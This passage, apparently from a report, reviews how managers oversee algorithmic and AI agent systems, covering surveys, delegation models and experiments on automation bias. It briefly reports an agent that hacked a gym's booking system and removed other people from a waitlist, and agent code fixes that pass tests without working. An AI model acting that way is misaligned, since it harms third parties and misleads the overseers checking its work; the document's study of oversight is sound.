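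The Joint Research Centre first found a much weaker relationship. The correlation between automated direction of work and autonomy was −0.04, so one accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation in the other. But Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues had not yet adjusted for sector or country, which may have hidden stronger relationships. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) later used the same data to examine each practice separately. Overall, they linked the practices to less autonomy, less freedom to take breaks and more stress. The links with less discretion and more intense work were strongest where software controlled how people did their tasks and how fast. Neither analysis shows that the software caused these conditions, since firms may install it where work is already hard.

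These findings need not contradict the 60% of managers who say their decisions improved. A screen that shows a manager which workers have fallen behind gives her useful information, but it also puts pressure on the person at the top of the list. The screen doesn't show her that pressure, so she has to ask the team about it, and the system's score probably won't account for any harm she discovers.

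### Company surveys about AI agents

The evidence on who supervises AI agents comes largely from companies that sell AI products or advice.

According to a column in The Irish Times, the consultancy McKinsey reported in 2026 that 40% of companies with revenue of at least $1 billion were using AI agents widely, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller companies the share was 22% and had not grown. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* reports that in a 2025 forecast by Microsoft, which sells agents, 41% of business leaders expected their teams to be training agents within five years and 36% expected them to be managing agents. Neither source shows how many line managers supervise agents now, because McKinsey counted companies and Microsoft reported expectations.

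Asana, which sells software for organising work, surveyed 2,025 office and professional workers in Britain and the United States in 2025. Six in ten of those who managed AI agents said that "confidently wrong outputs" made their jobs harder, according to ITPro. A third of all respondents did not know whom to contact when something went wrong with AI. In an OECD survey, a similar share of managers (28%) said that accountability was unclear, although the two surveys covered different people and different software.

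The column in The Irish Times says agents' errors are hard to catch partly because an agent may make a mistake and carry on, whereas ordinary software tends to crash or display a message when it fails. It also mentions an agent in Australia that hacked into a gym's system and removed other people from a waiting list to get its user into a Pilates class. Anyone who checked only whether the booking had succeeded would have found nothing wrong. In one of the column's more ordinary examples, a company's agents forecast demand for thousands of products and monitored stock levels. For the time being, the company still employed the people who used to do this work.

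### "AI brain fry"

Supervising several agents at once may also be tiring. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) defines "AI brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. For the study, the Boston Consulting Group and researchers at the University of California, Riverside, surveyed 1,488 full-time workers at large American companies. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced such fatigue, and that people who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk.

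About 9% of people in management and leadership reported fatigue, compared with 26% in marketing, 19% in human resources and 18% in software development, according to ITPro. Managers may cope better, or few of them may supervise agents closely yet.

This too is a company survey, by a consultancy that advises firms on adopting AI. Asking whether something has ever happened does not show how often it happens. People with heavy workloads may also both use more tools and tire more easily. The researchers link the fatigue to more errors, but the survey relied on self-reports, and tired people may misjudge their own errors.

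Some employers add to the load. According to an extract from the article on the blog beSpacific, firms encourage staff to build and oversee teams of agents by treating the amount of text their AI tools process as a proxy for performance and rewarding it. An employee can score well by running more agents than she can check.

### What supervising an agent involves

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 software developers who used agents at least weekly at work. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, who had trouble recruiting elsewhere because developers at other firms were wary of discussing confidential work.

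Developers differ from line managers in that they mostly supervise agents doing work they could do themselves, can read the resulting code, and often have automatic tests to run on it. The researchers also chose heavy users at well-resourced organisations, so these developers probably had better conditions for oversight than most people will have.

The developers set the agent up to prevent some mistakes, worked out a plan with it, watched it while it ran, and then reviewed the result. Setting up an agent is like a manager correcting a rota system's inputs, and the final review is like the check that the law often requires. Planning and watching have no close equivalent when software only delivers a finished ranking, and a reviewer's schedule may not include time for them.

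Reviewing was difficult because the developers had to assess code they had not written. Some took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for "efficient, not perfect" oversight. However, other researchers have found software fixes by agents that pass the tests but do not work. A line manager may not have even this imperfect check, since no automatic test can determine whether an agent's reply to a complaint was good enough to keep the customer.

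Managers can hardly avoid taking shortcuts once agents work faster than people can read. Suppose a manager supervises five agents that each answer 40 customer messages a day. Checking all 200 answers at three minutes each would take ten hours, so if she has one hour, she can check 20. If four answers are wrong and she picks her 20 at random, she has a 65% chance of missing all four, even if she would recognise any error she saw. She could improve her odds by checking the riskiest messages first, such as those about refunds. But if the agents are instructed to close complaints quickly, and the owners now want to win unhappy customers back, all 200 answers could follow the instructions and pass her check without serving the owners' new goal.

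## Economic theory on when a manager should be able to overrule the system

A firm that lets managers overrule its software can use their private information, such as news of a street market that the forecast missed. But the firm also risks decisions based on their mistakes or their own interests, since a manager may misjudge an applicant or favour people she would enjoy working with. *Discretion in Hiring*, a study of job tests at 15 firms, describes this trade-off and finds that managers who appeared to hire against the test's recommendations made worse hires on average.

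Economists analyse this problem with models of delegation, in which one party relies on another who may know more but wants something slightly different. These models can show what a firm would have to know about its managers and its software before deciding who should make the final decision, but they cannot show how often real managers are right.

### When checking does more harm than good

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a week, 50 of them wrong, and a manager reviews them all. She corrects 70% of the wrong decisions (35) but also wrongly changes 10% of the 950 good ones (95). The firm ends up with 110 bad decisions, the 15 she missed and the 95 she wrongly changed, instead of the 50 it would have had without her. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, her oversight does more harm than good.

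She judges 90% of the good decisions correctly, but good decisions outnumber bad ones by 19 to 1, so even a low rate of false alarms produces many errors. To break even, she could wrongly overrule no more than 35 good decisions, a false-alarm rate of 35 ÷ 950, or about 3.7%. A more accurate system makes her job harder. If only 10 of the 1,000 decisions were wrong, she would catch 7, and her false-alarm rate would have to stay below 7 ÷ 990, or about 0.7%.

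The answer can change if the two errors have different costs. Her review breaks even when leaving a wrong decision in place costs about 2.7 times (95 ÷ 35) as much as spoiling a good one. On a delivery platform, wrongly closing an honest courier's account might well cost five times as much as wrongly keeping a dishonest courier's open for another week. Her 35 catches would then make up for 175 spoiled decisions, and she spoils 95.

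Her time costs money too. At two minutes a decision, the review takes about 33 hours, which comes to $1,000 if she costs $30 an hour. If each error of either kind costs the firm $50, her catches save $1,750. That leaves $750 after paying for her time, enough to cover 15 spoiled decisions, so the highest tolerable false-alarm rate falls from 3.7% to 1.6%.

Reviewing fewer cases helps only if someone chooses them well. If the manager checks a random 200, she catches 7 errors and makes 19, so she does less harm but the break-even rate stays at 3.7%. Suppose instead that the system can pick out the 200 decisions in which it has the lowest confidence, and these include 30 of the 50 wrong ones. She catches 21 errors and wrongly changes 17 of the 170 correct decisions, so the firm has four fewer errors, and the review takes less than seven hours. The break-even rate rises to 21 ÷ 170, or about 12%.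 This assumes that she is as accurate on doubtful cases as on easy ones, which may be optimistic.

### The right to decide and actual control

The manager in this example studies every case, but in practice she may have the right to overrule without knowing enough to use it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions.

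In their model, a boss and a subordinate choose among several projects that look identical at first. At least one project would be very bad for each of them, so neither wants to pick blindly. Each can put effort into finding out what the projects are worth. More effort raises the chance of learning everything, but someone who fails learns nothing. The boss's favourite project is worth *B* to her, and the subordinate's favourite is worth *αB* to her, where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the subordinate's choice suits her.

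When the boss has formal authority and knows the projects, she picks her own favourite. When she doesn't know them, she approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because it is worth something to her and a blind choice could be a disaster. If she learns the projects with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, her expected gain before the cost of her effort is:

*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *αB*

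A boss who investigates more keeps more control, but she also overrules her subordinate more often, so the subordinate has less reason to find anything out. Giving the subordinate formal authority restores that motive, but it also leads to decisions the boss would not have chosen. Aghion and Tirole therefore expect firms to delegate decisions that matter little to the boss and a lot to the subordinate, or that lie outside the boss's expertise.

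The model also applies to a line manager who approves a system's proposals, with the manager as the boss and the software as the subordinate. She has formal authority, but if she has 18 seconds for each case, real authority lies with the software and the people who configured it. Aghion and Tirole show that bosses approve more proposals without checking them when they have many subordinates or when a decision is urgent.

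They also conclude that a firm should give its bosses somewhat more subordinates than they can supervise well, because an overloaded boss cannot interfere much and her subordinates therefore show more initiative. Being overruled does not reduce software's initiative, so a firm that overloads the people supervising its software loses control without gaining this benefit.

A manager who rarely overrides the system may still be checking its decisions. Aghion and Tirole consider a boss who can reverse a decision only after it has taken effect, and at a cost. If changing a published rota costs $200 in phone calls and lost goodwill, a manager should leave a $100 mistake alone and step in only when a mistake would cost more than $200.

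Formal authority also affects what people tell each other. A subordinate may keep information from a boss who could use it to overrule him, unless their interests are close enough. For example, a shop manager who knows that Tuesday mornings are quiet may sensibly leave this out of the records, because the system would cut the hours she uses to train new staff. Head office's rota system, however accurate, would then be working from incomplete data.

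### How a good system can make a manager stop looking

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts this model by replacing the boss who investigates with an AI system. The system finds the firm's best option with a known probability, at no extra cost, and otherwise finds nothing. The manager still has to work to learn about the options, and her favourite may differ from the firm's.

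The firm decides in advance whether the system or the manager has authority. If the system has it, the firm carries out the system's choice and asks the manager only when the system doesn't make one. If the manager has it, she picks her own favourite when she knows the options and otherwise accepts the system's suggestion.

A manager's effort matters only when her knowledge can change the result. If the system has authority and finds an answer 90% of the time, nine-tenths of her work is wasted, so she does less of it. Athey and colleagues say she is tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel". She tries harder when she has authority, but still less hard than she would alone, because a good system gives her an acceptable fallback.

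An invented example, using a simple effort cost from the paper, shows how much this can matter. The firm gains $100 from its best option and $80 from the manager's favourite. The manager values the firm's best option half as much as her favourite.

| How often the system finds the best option | Who has authority | How often the manager learns the options | Expected value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
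| No system | Manager | 100% | $80.00 |
| 50% | System | 50% | $70.00 |
| 50% | Manager | 75% | $72.50 |
| 90% | System | 10% | $90.80 |
| 90% | Manager | 55% | $84.50 |

With these numbers, a system that works half the time leaves the firm worse off than no system, whoever has authority. The firm gains from the system's successes but loses more from the manager's reduced effort. A system that works 90% of the time is good enough to decide, even though the manager has almost stopped paying attention. The example favors the manager by assuming that she would learn everything if she worked alone.

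Athey and colleagues draw some odd recommendations from this. A firm may do better with a less reliable system than it could build, so that the manager stays alert. It may even want a system that proposes options she dislikes, since she will then work to avoid them. Both recommendations assume that authority is the firm's only way to motivate her. A firm that could reward accurate reviews directly would have less reason to use a worse system. For most firms, the more useful point is that a manager's accuracy before the system was introduced may overstate how well she will check it.

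### Limiting exceptions without judging each one

Firms can also give managers partial discretion. In *Selecting Applicants*, Frankel (2021) works out the best rule for a firm that must hire a fixed share of a large pool of applicants. The firm and the manager both see every applicant's test result, but only the manager knows how the interview went. She also has a personal bias for or against each applicant. The firm wants the highest average quality among its hires, while the manager values each applicant by quality plus her bias. The firm cannot pay her by results, so it can only restrict whom she may choose.

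If quality, measurement errors and biases all follow normal distributions, one good restriction is to require a minimum average test score among the people the manager hires and otherwise let her choose freely.

Suppose a manager must hire four people with an average test score of at least 70, and an applicant who scored 50 impresses her. She can hire him if the other three score 70, 75 and 85, for example, which brings the average to 70. An applicant who scored 68 would be much easier to fit in. Because the rule makes large departures from the test harder than small ones, she has a reason to save the large ones for people she feels strongly about. Head office does not have to decide whether any single exception was justified. A bonus for following the test is cruder, because she loses the same amount for overruling it on a near-tie as for rejecting its clearest recommendation.

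The minimum should be higher for a manager who judges people badly or has stronger biases. When the firm doesn't know which kind of manager it has, Frankel finds conditions under which a single minimum for all managers is still the best policy. Managers who are well informed or strongly biased will go down to the minimum, while those with little information and little bias will rely more on the test and stay above it. The firm therefore cannot tell from the number of exceptions a manager makes whether she is well informed or strongly biased.

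Frankel's result requires a large pool, because luck would dominate in a group of four. It also assumes that the manager learns from interviews without effort, which leaves out the problem that Athey and colleagues study. Finally, it assumes that the firm cares only about the average quality of its hires, whereas *When Should a Principal Delegate to an Agent in Selection Processes?* (2025) examines how delegation affects fairness as well as quality.

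### Why a manager may defer against her own judgement

In Frankel's model, the manager departs from the test as far as the rule allows, but real managers may be afraid to. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, consider someone who sees a recommendation and then chooses between a safe action and a risky one. For a hiring manager, rejecting an applicant is safe and accepting one is risky. She and the firm agree on how bad each mistake is, but she suffers an extra penalty if she goes against the recommendation and turns out to be wrong.

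Suppose that a firm loses 1 unit when it rejects a good applicant and 3 when it hires a bad one. It wants to hire anyone whose chance of being bad is at most 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25%. Now suppose the system recommends rejection, and blame would add a further 6 units to the manager's own loss if she hired against its advice and the applicant turned out to be bad. She will hire only if that chance is at most 1 ÷ (1 + 3 + 6), or 10%. If she weighs the recommendation and her own interview and thinks an applicant has a 20% chance of being bad, she will reject him even though the firm would want to hire him.

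McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a larger penalty never reduces adherence and never improves the firm's results. The distortion tends to be greatest in uncertain cases, where the manager fears a mistake whatever she does. If the penalty is large and the manager knows much more than the system, any recommendation can be worse than none, because she ignores what she knows to follow it.

Office life could create such a penalty in several ways. A hiring manager can defend a disappointing employee more easily if he also scored well on the test. If she rejects someone who would have been excellent, nobody finds out. Her superiors will therefore notice many of the cases where she was wrong to overrule the test and few of the cases where she was wrong to follow it. If they blame her only for the mistakes they notice, she will defer to the test.

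A bonus for adherence can have a more extreme effect, because the manager loses it even when her override is correct. In the same example, if an override costs her more than 1 unit, she will reject an applicant she knows to be good.

The proof assumes that the manager weighs the evidence correctly apart from her fear of blame. An overconfident manager might make better decisions if she feared blame somewhat. The reviewer who spoiled 95 good decisions would do better if a penalty made her overrule the system only when she was nearly certain. If she then caught 20 errors and spoiled 10 good decisions, the firm would have 40 bad decisions instead of 110. A firm can't tell whether to encourage or discourage overrides until it knows which mistake its managers are making.

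McLaughlin and Spiess also suggest changing the recommendations. A system could return "don't know" in borderline cases, leaving the manager to decide without a recommendation to contradict. They show that a well-designed system with this third answer can do at least as well as either the machine or the person alone, as long as "don't know" carries no penalty of its own. Where the system shows a risk score, it could hide scores in the middle of the range. Hiding them loses information but may stop people from treating a weak signal as an instruction.

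### The moral crumple zone

Following the system protects a manager only if her superiors accept that as an excuse, and they may not. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes accidents in which a person was blamed for the failure of an automated system over which they had little control. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

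One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of a crucial water level, so the operators inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed "human error". The operators had made serious mistakes, but other people had designed the control room, and the plant's managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

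Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, faced possible criminal charges for failing to intervene, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island were blamed for intervening.

These are a few well-known accidents involving reactors and vehicles, so they cannot show how often line managers end up in the same position. But a manager who approves 200 decisions an hour is in a similar one. Her name is on every decision, and an investigator looking into a bad one will find her name before finding whoever set the target or the workload. Ben Green raises the same problem from a legal perspective when he worries that agencies can blame a powerless official.

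Blaming managers for missed errors as well as failed overrides would remove the advantage of deferring to the system. But it would not give them the time or information to find errors, and a manager afraid of blame might change more good decisions to protect herself. Superiors could judge her more fairly by checking a random sample of all her cases, including those she left alone, and asking what she could have known at the time. This would also reveal cases where she should have overridden the system but didn't, which normally stay hidden.

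### When the firm has the wrong target

Most of these models assume that everyone accepts the system's target, though the system sometimes misses it. The manager may be biased, lazy or afraid, but the firm knows what it wants and would recognise it given the facts. When the target no longer serves the firm's strategy, the manager and the firm may disagree about what counts as an error, and the models can give the wrong answer about when the manager should be able to overrule the system.

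In the example of 1,000 decisions, 50 were wrong by the system's target before the manager's review and 110 were wrong afterwards. If the owners have switched from competing on price to competing on service, and 200 of the 950 decisions that met the target are bad for the new strategy, then there were 250 bad decisions before her review. She changed 95 of the 950, and 80 of those changes corrected decisions that were bad for the strategy. After her review there are 150 bad decisions: 15 original errors she missed, 120 decisions that met the target but not the strategy and that she left alone, and 15 good decisions she spoiled. Measured against the strategy, she reduced errors by 100, but the firm's report shows an increase of 60 because it uses the system's target.

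The choice of who should have authority can reverse as well. In the earlier table, a system that found the best option 90% of the time should have had final authority. Suppose the option it finds is best only by the old target and is worth $50 to the firm instead of $100. With the system in charge, the firm expects $90.80 but gets $45.80. It would get $64.25 with the manager in charge. The manager's advantage depends on her understanding the new strategy. If her favourite option were worth only $30 to the firm, the system should still decide.

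Athey and colleagues consider a biased system that sometimes recommends a worse option, but the firm in their model knows how often this happens. They also mention the difficulty of giving an AI system the right objective, but leave it out of the main model. A firm that doesn't know its target is out of date has no reason to shift authority to the manager.

Reviewing only uncertain cases doesn't help either, since a system can be very sure of a decision that serves the wrong goal. For the same reason, a "don't know" answer would rarely appear where the manager most needed to disagree. McLaughlin and Spiess note that if the decision-maker and the system's designer disagree about how serious different mistakes are, pressure to follow the recommendation may improve decisions. But this is an improvement only by the designer's judgment, and if that judgment is wrong, the pressure makes decisions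 worse.

Aghion and Tirole contrast their approach with models of monitoring, in which both sides know beforehand which actions are wrong, such as stealing from the company. In those models, closer monitoring reliably improves behaviour. A firm that tracks managers' adherence to the system similarly treats overrides as if they were already known to be wrong. If the system's target is out of date, closer tracking only makes managers pursue that target more faithfully.

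Frankel's rule works somewhat better, although it assumes that the firm knows how test results relate to quality. In one version of his model, the test measures technical skill and the manager judges social skill, to which she gives more weight than the firm does. Frankel calls her an "advocate" and treats the extra weight as a bias, but he notes that the disagreement could also come from different beliefs. If the firm has just decided to compete on service, her weighting may fit its strategy better than the test does. A minimum average score still lets her hire some low scorers who are good with customers, as long as others in the group score well. But if head office attributes these hires to bias and raises the minimum, she will have to reject more such applicants.

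## Controlled experiments on how well people catch a system's mistakes

The reviewer who caught 70% of wrong decisions and overturned 10% of good ones was a made-up example. To measure how real people perform, researchers run experiments in which they usually know which recommendations are wrong, and count how many of the wrong ones participants reject.

To catch a system's mistake, a reviewer has to notice that something is wrong, know what the right decision would be, and be willing to act. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, similarly distinguish the understanding an overseer needs to recognise a problem from the control needed to intervene. People can meet one of the three requirements without the others, so an experiment that records only whether they followed the advice cannot show which one they failed to meet.

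### Hard questions and legal checklists

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment on 122 questions that an AI model had answered with low confidence. Some participants saw the model's two candidate answers before giving their own. Of these participants, 77.0% adopted the model's suggestion when it was right and 61.0% did when it was wrong. The gap of 16 percentage points suggests that participants noticed some errors, though they accepted most. Seeing the model's answers helped people on the questions it got right and made no significant difference on those it got wrong.

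Even when participants rejected a wrong suggestion, they gave the right answer only 28.9% of the time. The earlier arithmetic for sending managers only the cases in which a system is unsure assumed that managers judge doubtful cases as accurately as easy ones, but participants here judged doubtful cases badly.

Few of a line manager's decisions have known answers, as test questions do, but the gap between noticing a mistake and correcting it probably still applies. A manager who can see that Saturday's rota has too few staff still has to decide whether to add one person or three.

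Another recent experiment, on default judgments, had a more encouraging result. A court can issue a default judgment when the person being sued does not respond, but somebody must first check that the claim meets a list of requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compares people doing this check alone, an AI assistant alone, and people working with the assistant. The assistant did better than unaided people on every requirement. People working with it caught most of its mistakes, and on most requirements they did at least as well as the assistant alone. They sometimes accepted wrong advice on points that unaided reviewers got right, but they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its wrong advice.

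The type of task may explain much of the difference. A reviewer who checks one stated requirement at a time knows what to look for, as does a manager checking a dismissal file for a wrong attendance record. Judging whether a rota gives customers enough help is less clear-cut. In both experiments the system missed its own target, so neither shows whether people can recognise a bad target.

### Choosing between equally good applicants

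In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues gave people biased hiring advice. They recruited 575 people in the United States online, paid each $8.65 for about 25 minutes, and could use the data from 528. Participants read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Four of the applicants were equally qualified: two white men and two Asian, Black or Hispanic men. The fifth was unqualified, so anyone who avoided him had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

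Everyone first chose without advice, then did three more rounds with a simulated AI system whose recommendations were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers took the moderate bias from the way three real language models had ranked résumés, and also reversed it so that some participants saw a system biased against white applicants. These were the results for well-paid jobs such as construction manager:

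| Advice | How often the AI favoured white applicants | How often participants chose mostly white applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for white applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white applicants | 0% | 9% |

Participants matched the moderately biased system almost exactly. They resisted severe bias a little, which suggests that some noticed it. Even among people who later rated the recommendations as poor, severe bias against white applicants for well-paid jobs lowered the chance of choosing mostly white applicants by 44.6 percentage points compared with no advice. Hiring experience made no detectable difference, although Wilson and colleagues treated that analysis as exploratory.

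These participants had little reason to resist the advice, because all four main applicants were equally good and following it never produced a worse interview list. Someone short of time could sensibly use it to break a tie. The discrimination is visible mainly across many decisions, and each participant made only four. A line manager who hires a few people a year also sees too few decisions to notice it easily. Someone who sees all the firm's hiring records can find such a bias more easily, which is why Gaube and colleagues recommend separate oversight of a system's results over time.

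Choosing the unqualified applicant, whom the AI never recommended, was the only unambiguous mistake in the experiment. Participants made it in 345 of 2,300 rounds (15%). Wilson and colleagues took this as a sign of inattention and excluded those rounds. They also excluded 429 others because of an error in the recommendations shown, which left 1,526.

The University of Washington press release *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025) adds that bias fell by 13% when participants began with a test of their unconscious associations. The paper gives weaker support for this. The order of the two tasks had a significant effect that depended on the type of job, but no follow-up comparison between individual groups was significant.

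### Professionals with fair and biased advice

In summer 2023 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The human resources professionals chose whom to hire, and the bankers chose whom to lend to.

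The applicants were real people who had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers. Each human resources professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, after seeing their gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score. Professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had got more sums right. A third of the participants decided alone, a third had advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" system that used both. The generic system strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

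The professionals chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, even when the grades were far apart. Choosing at random would have given 50%. They were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one. Most would have earned more by always following either system, but those who received advice earned no more than those who didn't.

The biased advice still affected who got hired or received a loan. Professionals working alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared when they used the fair system and turned into discrimination against women when they used the generic one. People can therefore pass on a system's bias even if they follow its advice only slightly more often than chance.

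Unlike most experiments in this field, this one bears on systems with the wrong target. The generic system was good at its assigned task. In the hiring version, it classified 91% of applicants correctly, against 85% for the fair system, although the researchers did not check either figure on a separate set of people. Its fault was that it put performance ahead of equal treatment. A participant who rejected its advice for that reason could expect to lose money, much like a manager who gets a bonus for following the system.

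The researchers had pointed out the problem, so the professionals' willingness to act on it may have mattered more than their ability to notice it. In interviews afterwards, 13 of the professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer, and they showed no wish to challenge company guidelines. Thirteen volunteers are too few to show how common this attitude is. The attitude might also have a different effect when the system's target is commercially out of date, because a manager who overrides that system would be acting for the employer.

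The participants were similar to real managers, but the task was simpler than real hiring. They saw six characteristics of each candidate on a screen, much less than a manager would learn from an interview, and they didn't have to work with the person they chose.

### Whether better advice makes people less careful

Before his critique of oversight laws, Ben Green ran experiments with the computer scientist Yiling Chen on how people use risk scores for criminal defendants. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) found that people responded to the scores by raising their estimates of risk more for black defendants than for white ones.

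Later that year, Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked members of the public, recruited online, to predict whether defendants would break the terms of their release before trial, or to assess the risk of a loan. Almost every way of presenting the algorithm's score made predictions more accurate. But no presentation led people to rely on the score more when it performed well and less when it performed badly, and people could not judge their own accuracy or the score's. People can become more accurate by moving their guesses closer to a good score, without catching any of its errors. Neither the participants nor the courtroom setting resembles line management, but the result suggests that firms cannot take better decisions as proof of effective oversight.

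In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua used a task much closer to a manager's work. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software engineering job. Some had no AI advice, and the others had advice from a perfect, good or weaker system and knew which. The applications came from an OECD survey that had tested people's mathematical ability, so Dell'Acqua could check every judgement against a real score.

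Like Athey and colleagues, he expected people to put in less effort when the system was better. In his model, a recruiter who reads an application carefully always makes the right decision. Suppose she thinks careful reading is worth the effort only if it lowers her chance of a mistake by more than 10 percentage points. She will then read carefully only when the system puts the applicant's chance of being good between 10% and 90%. If it puts the chance at 92%, she accepts him without reading and is wrong 8% of the time. She would make no mistakes with a useless system, because she would read everything, and could avoid them with a perfect one by copying it. She makes mistakes when the system is good enough that she stops reading some applications but is still sometimes wrong.

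In the experiment, recruiters given higher-quality AI advice were less accurate than those given lower-quality advice. They also spent less time on each application and were more likely to select the candidates the AI recommended. Recruiters given the lower-quality advice improved as they went along.

The paper's title describes only part of what happened. The results came mainly from experienced recruiters, who did worse than inexperienced ones when the advice was better. With the perfect system, anyone who simply copied the advice would have made no mistakes, so every error in that group came from overruling correct advice. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a popular retelling in which recruiters with good AI became "lazy, careless, and less skilled". That account omits the experienced recruiters who relied on their own judgment when they should have followed the system.

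### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias and algorithm aversion are opposite failures, but the same person can show both. Suppose a manager reviews 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, and accepts them at the rates from the experiment on hard questions. She accepts 12 of the 20 wrong recommendations and rejects 18 of the 80 right ones. She follows about 74% of the recommendations overall, a figure that reveals neither problem. If head office persuades her to trust the system more without helping her tell good recommendations from bad, she will probably reject fewer good ones but accept more bad ones.

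Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals in their experiment as averse to algorithms, but no participant received advice from a person, so the professionals may have preferred their own judgement to anyone else's. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux found that recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from AI, as summarised in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026). The recruiters' personalities, including their self-confidence, also affected how they saw the AI's advice.

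Automation bias is more likely when people believe that a system is very accurate, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did. Wilson and colleagues cite research by Cao and Huang in which people over-relied on an AI system less often when the task was easy. People also accept advice more readily when it supports what they already wanted to do. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals followed the generic system more often when its preferences matched their own, and overrode the fair one to favour the applicants they preferred. The same person can therefore look too trusting or too sceptical, depending on which applicant the system recommends.

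According to studies that Green and Chen reviewed, people are more likely to become averse to an algorithm after seeing it fail, because they forgive its errors less readily than a person's. Professionals interviewed by Gaudeul and colleagues were happy for AI to analyse data, less happy for it to guide a decision, and least happy for it to judge something as personal as an interview. They were also more willing to accept its help with trivial decisions than with important ones.

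Concern about appearances can also make people reject advice. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) found that workers relied less on AI recommendations when they were worried about their image at work. The drop was equivalent to overruling a random 14% of the recommendations that the comparison group accepted. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, fear of blame instead makes people defer. Both could be right, since a manager has a reason to follow the system if her superiors investigate failed overrides, and a reason to depart from it if they might think she can't do her job without it. Neither pressure helps her see which recommendations are wrong.

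### Explanations, accuracy figures and accountability

There is only weak evidence that people find a system's errors more easily when they can see why it made a recommendation. In The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, researchers describe their own experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after the algorithm was explained to them and they had used it for several rounds. Green and Chen cite two similar results, that people made no better decisions with a simple model than with one whose workings they could not see, and that changing the explanation did not change their accuracy.

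Wilson and colleagues also cite more favourable studies. In some, explanations reduced excessive reliance, though the effect often depended on the type of explanation. In another, by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations were more useful when the task was hard. An explanation can help only if the reader can find a fault in it. In the invented shop, a manager who knows about the street market can judge whether "forecast 60 customers" is plausible, but "applicant scored 0.71 on fit" contains nothing she can check.

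Gaudeul and colleagues gave their participants an unusually plain explanation. The screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, so anyone using the biased generic system could see that it lowered women's grades because of their gender. Participants still followed it as often as the fair one. But no group received advice without these details, so the experiment can't show whether the explanation reduced how often people followed the biased system.

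Telling people how accurate a system is changes how much they trust it, which is useful only if the information is true. Some studies that Green and Chen reviewed found that people trusted an algorithm described as accurate even when its output was random. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment received honest descriptions, and those who knew that their system was weaker worked harder. An honest warning can therefore make people more attentive, but it covers the whole system and does not show which recommendations are wrong. A confidence score for each case might show this if the system is less confident when it is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* used the model's confidence to select hard questions for people to answer, but people still adopted most of its wrong suggestions on those questions.

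Paying people for good decisions is a mild form of accountability, but it did not make the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment follow the advice that would have earned them more. Having to defend a decision to a superior is a different pressure, which could make a manager either more thorough or just more cautious.

### Experience, stakes and feedback

Critics can reasonably object that a stranger doing a 25-minute task online is a poor stand-in for a manager. The stranger has no experience of the work, loses nothing if the decision is bad, and never learns how it turned out. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the AI Act, cites an online laboratory experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants could not identify and improve incorrect recommendations. That result may be weak evidence of how a manager who has run the same shop for ten years would perform.

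The studies of professionals answer the objection about experience fairly well. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, 44% of the professionals had more than five years' experience and 55% often used software to support their decisions, yet they failed to treat fair and biased advice differently. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, experience helped people with a weak system and hurt them with a strong one. A firm therefore cannot assume that an experienced manager will oversee a system better.

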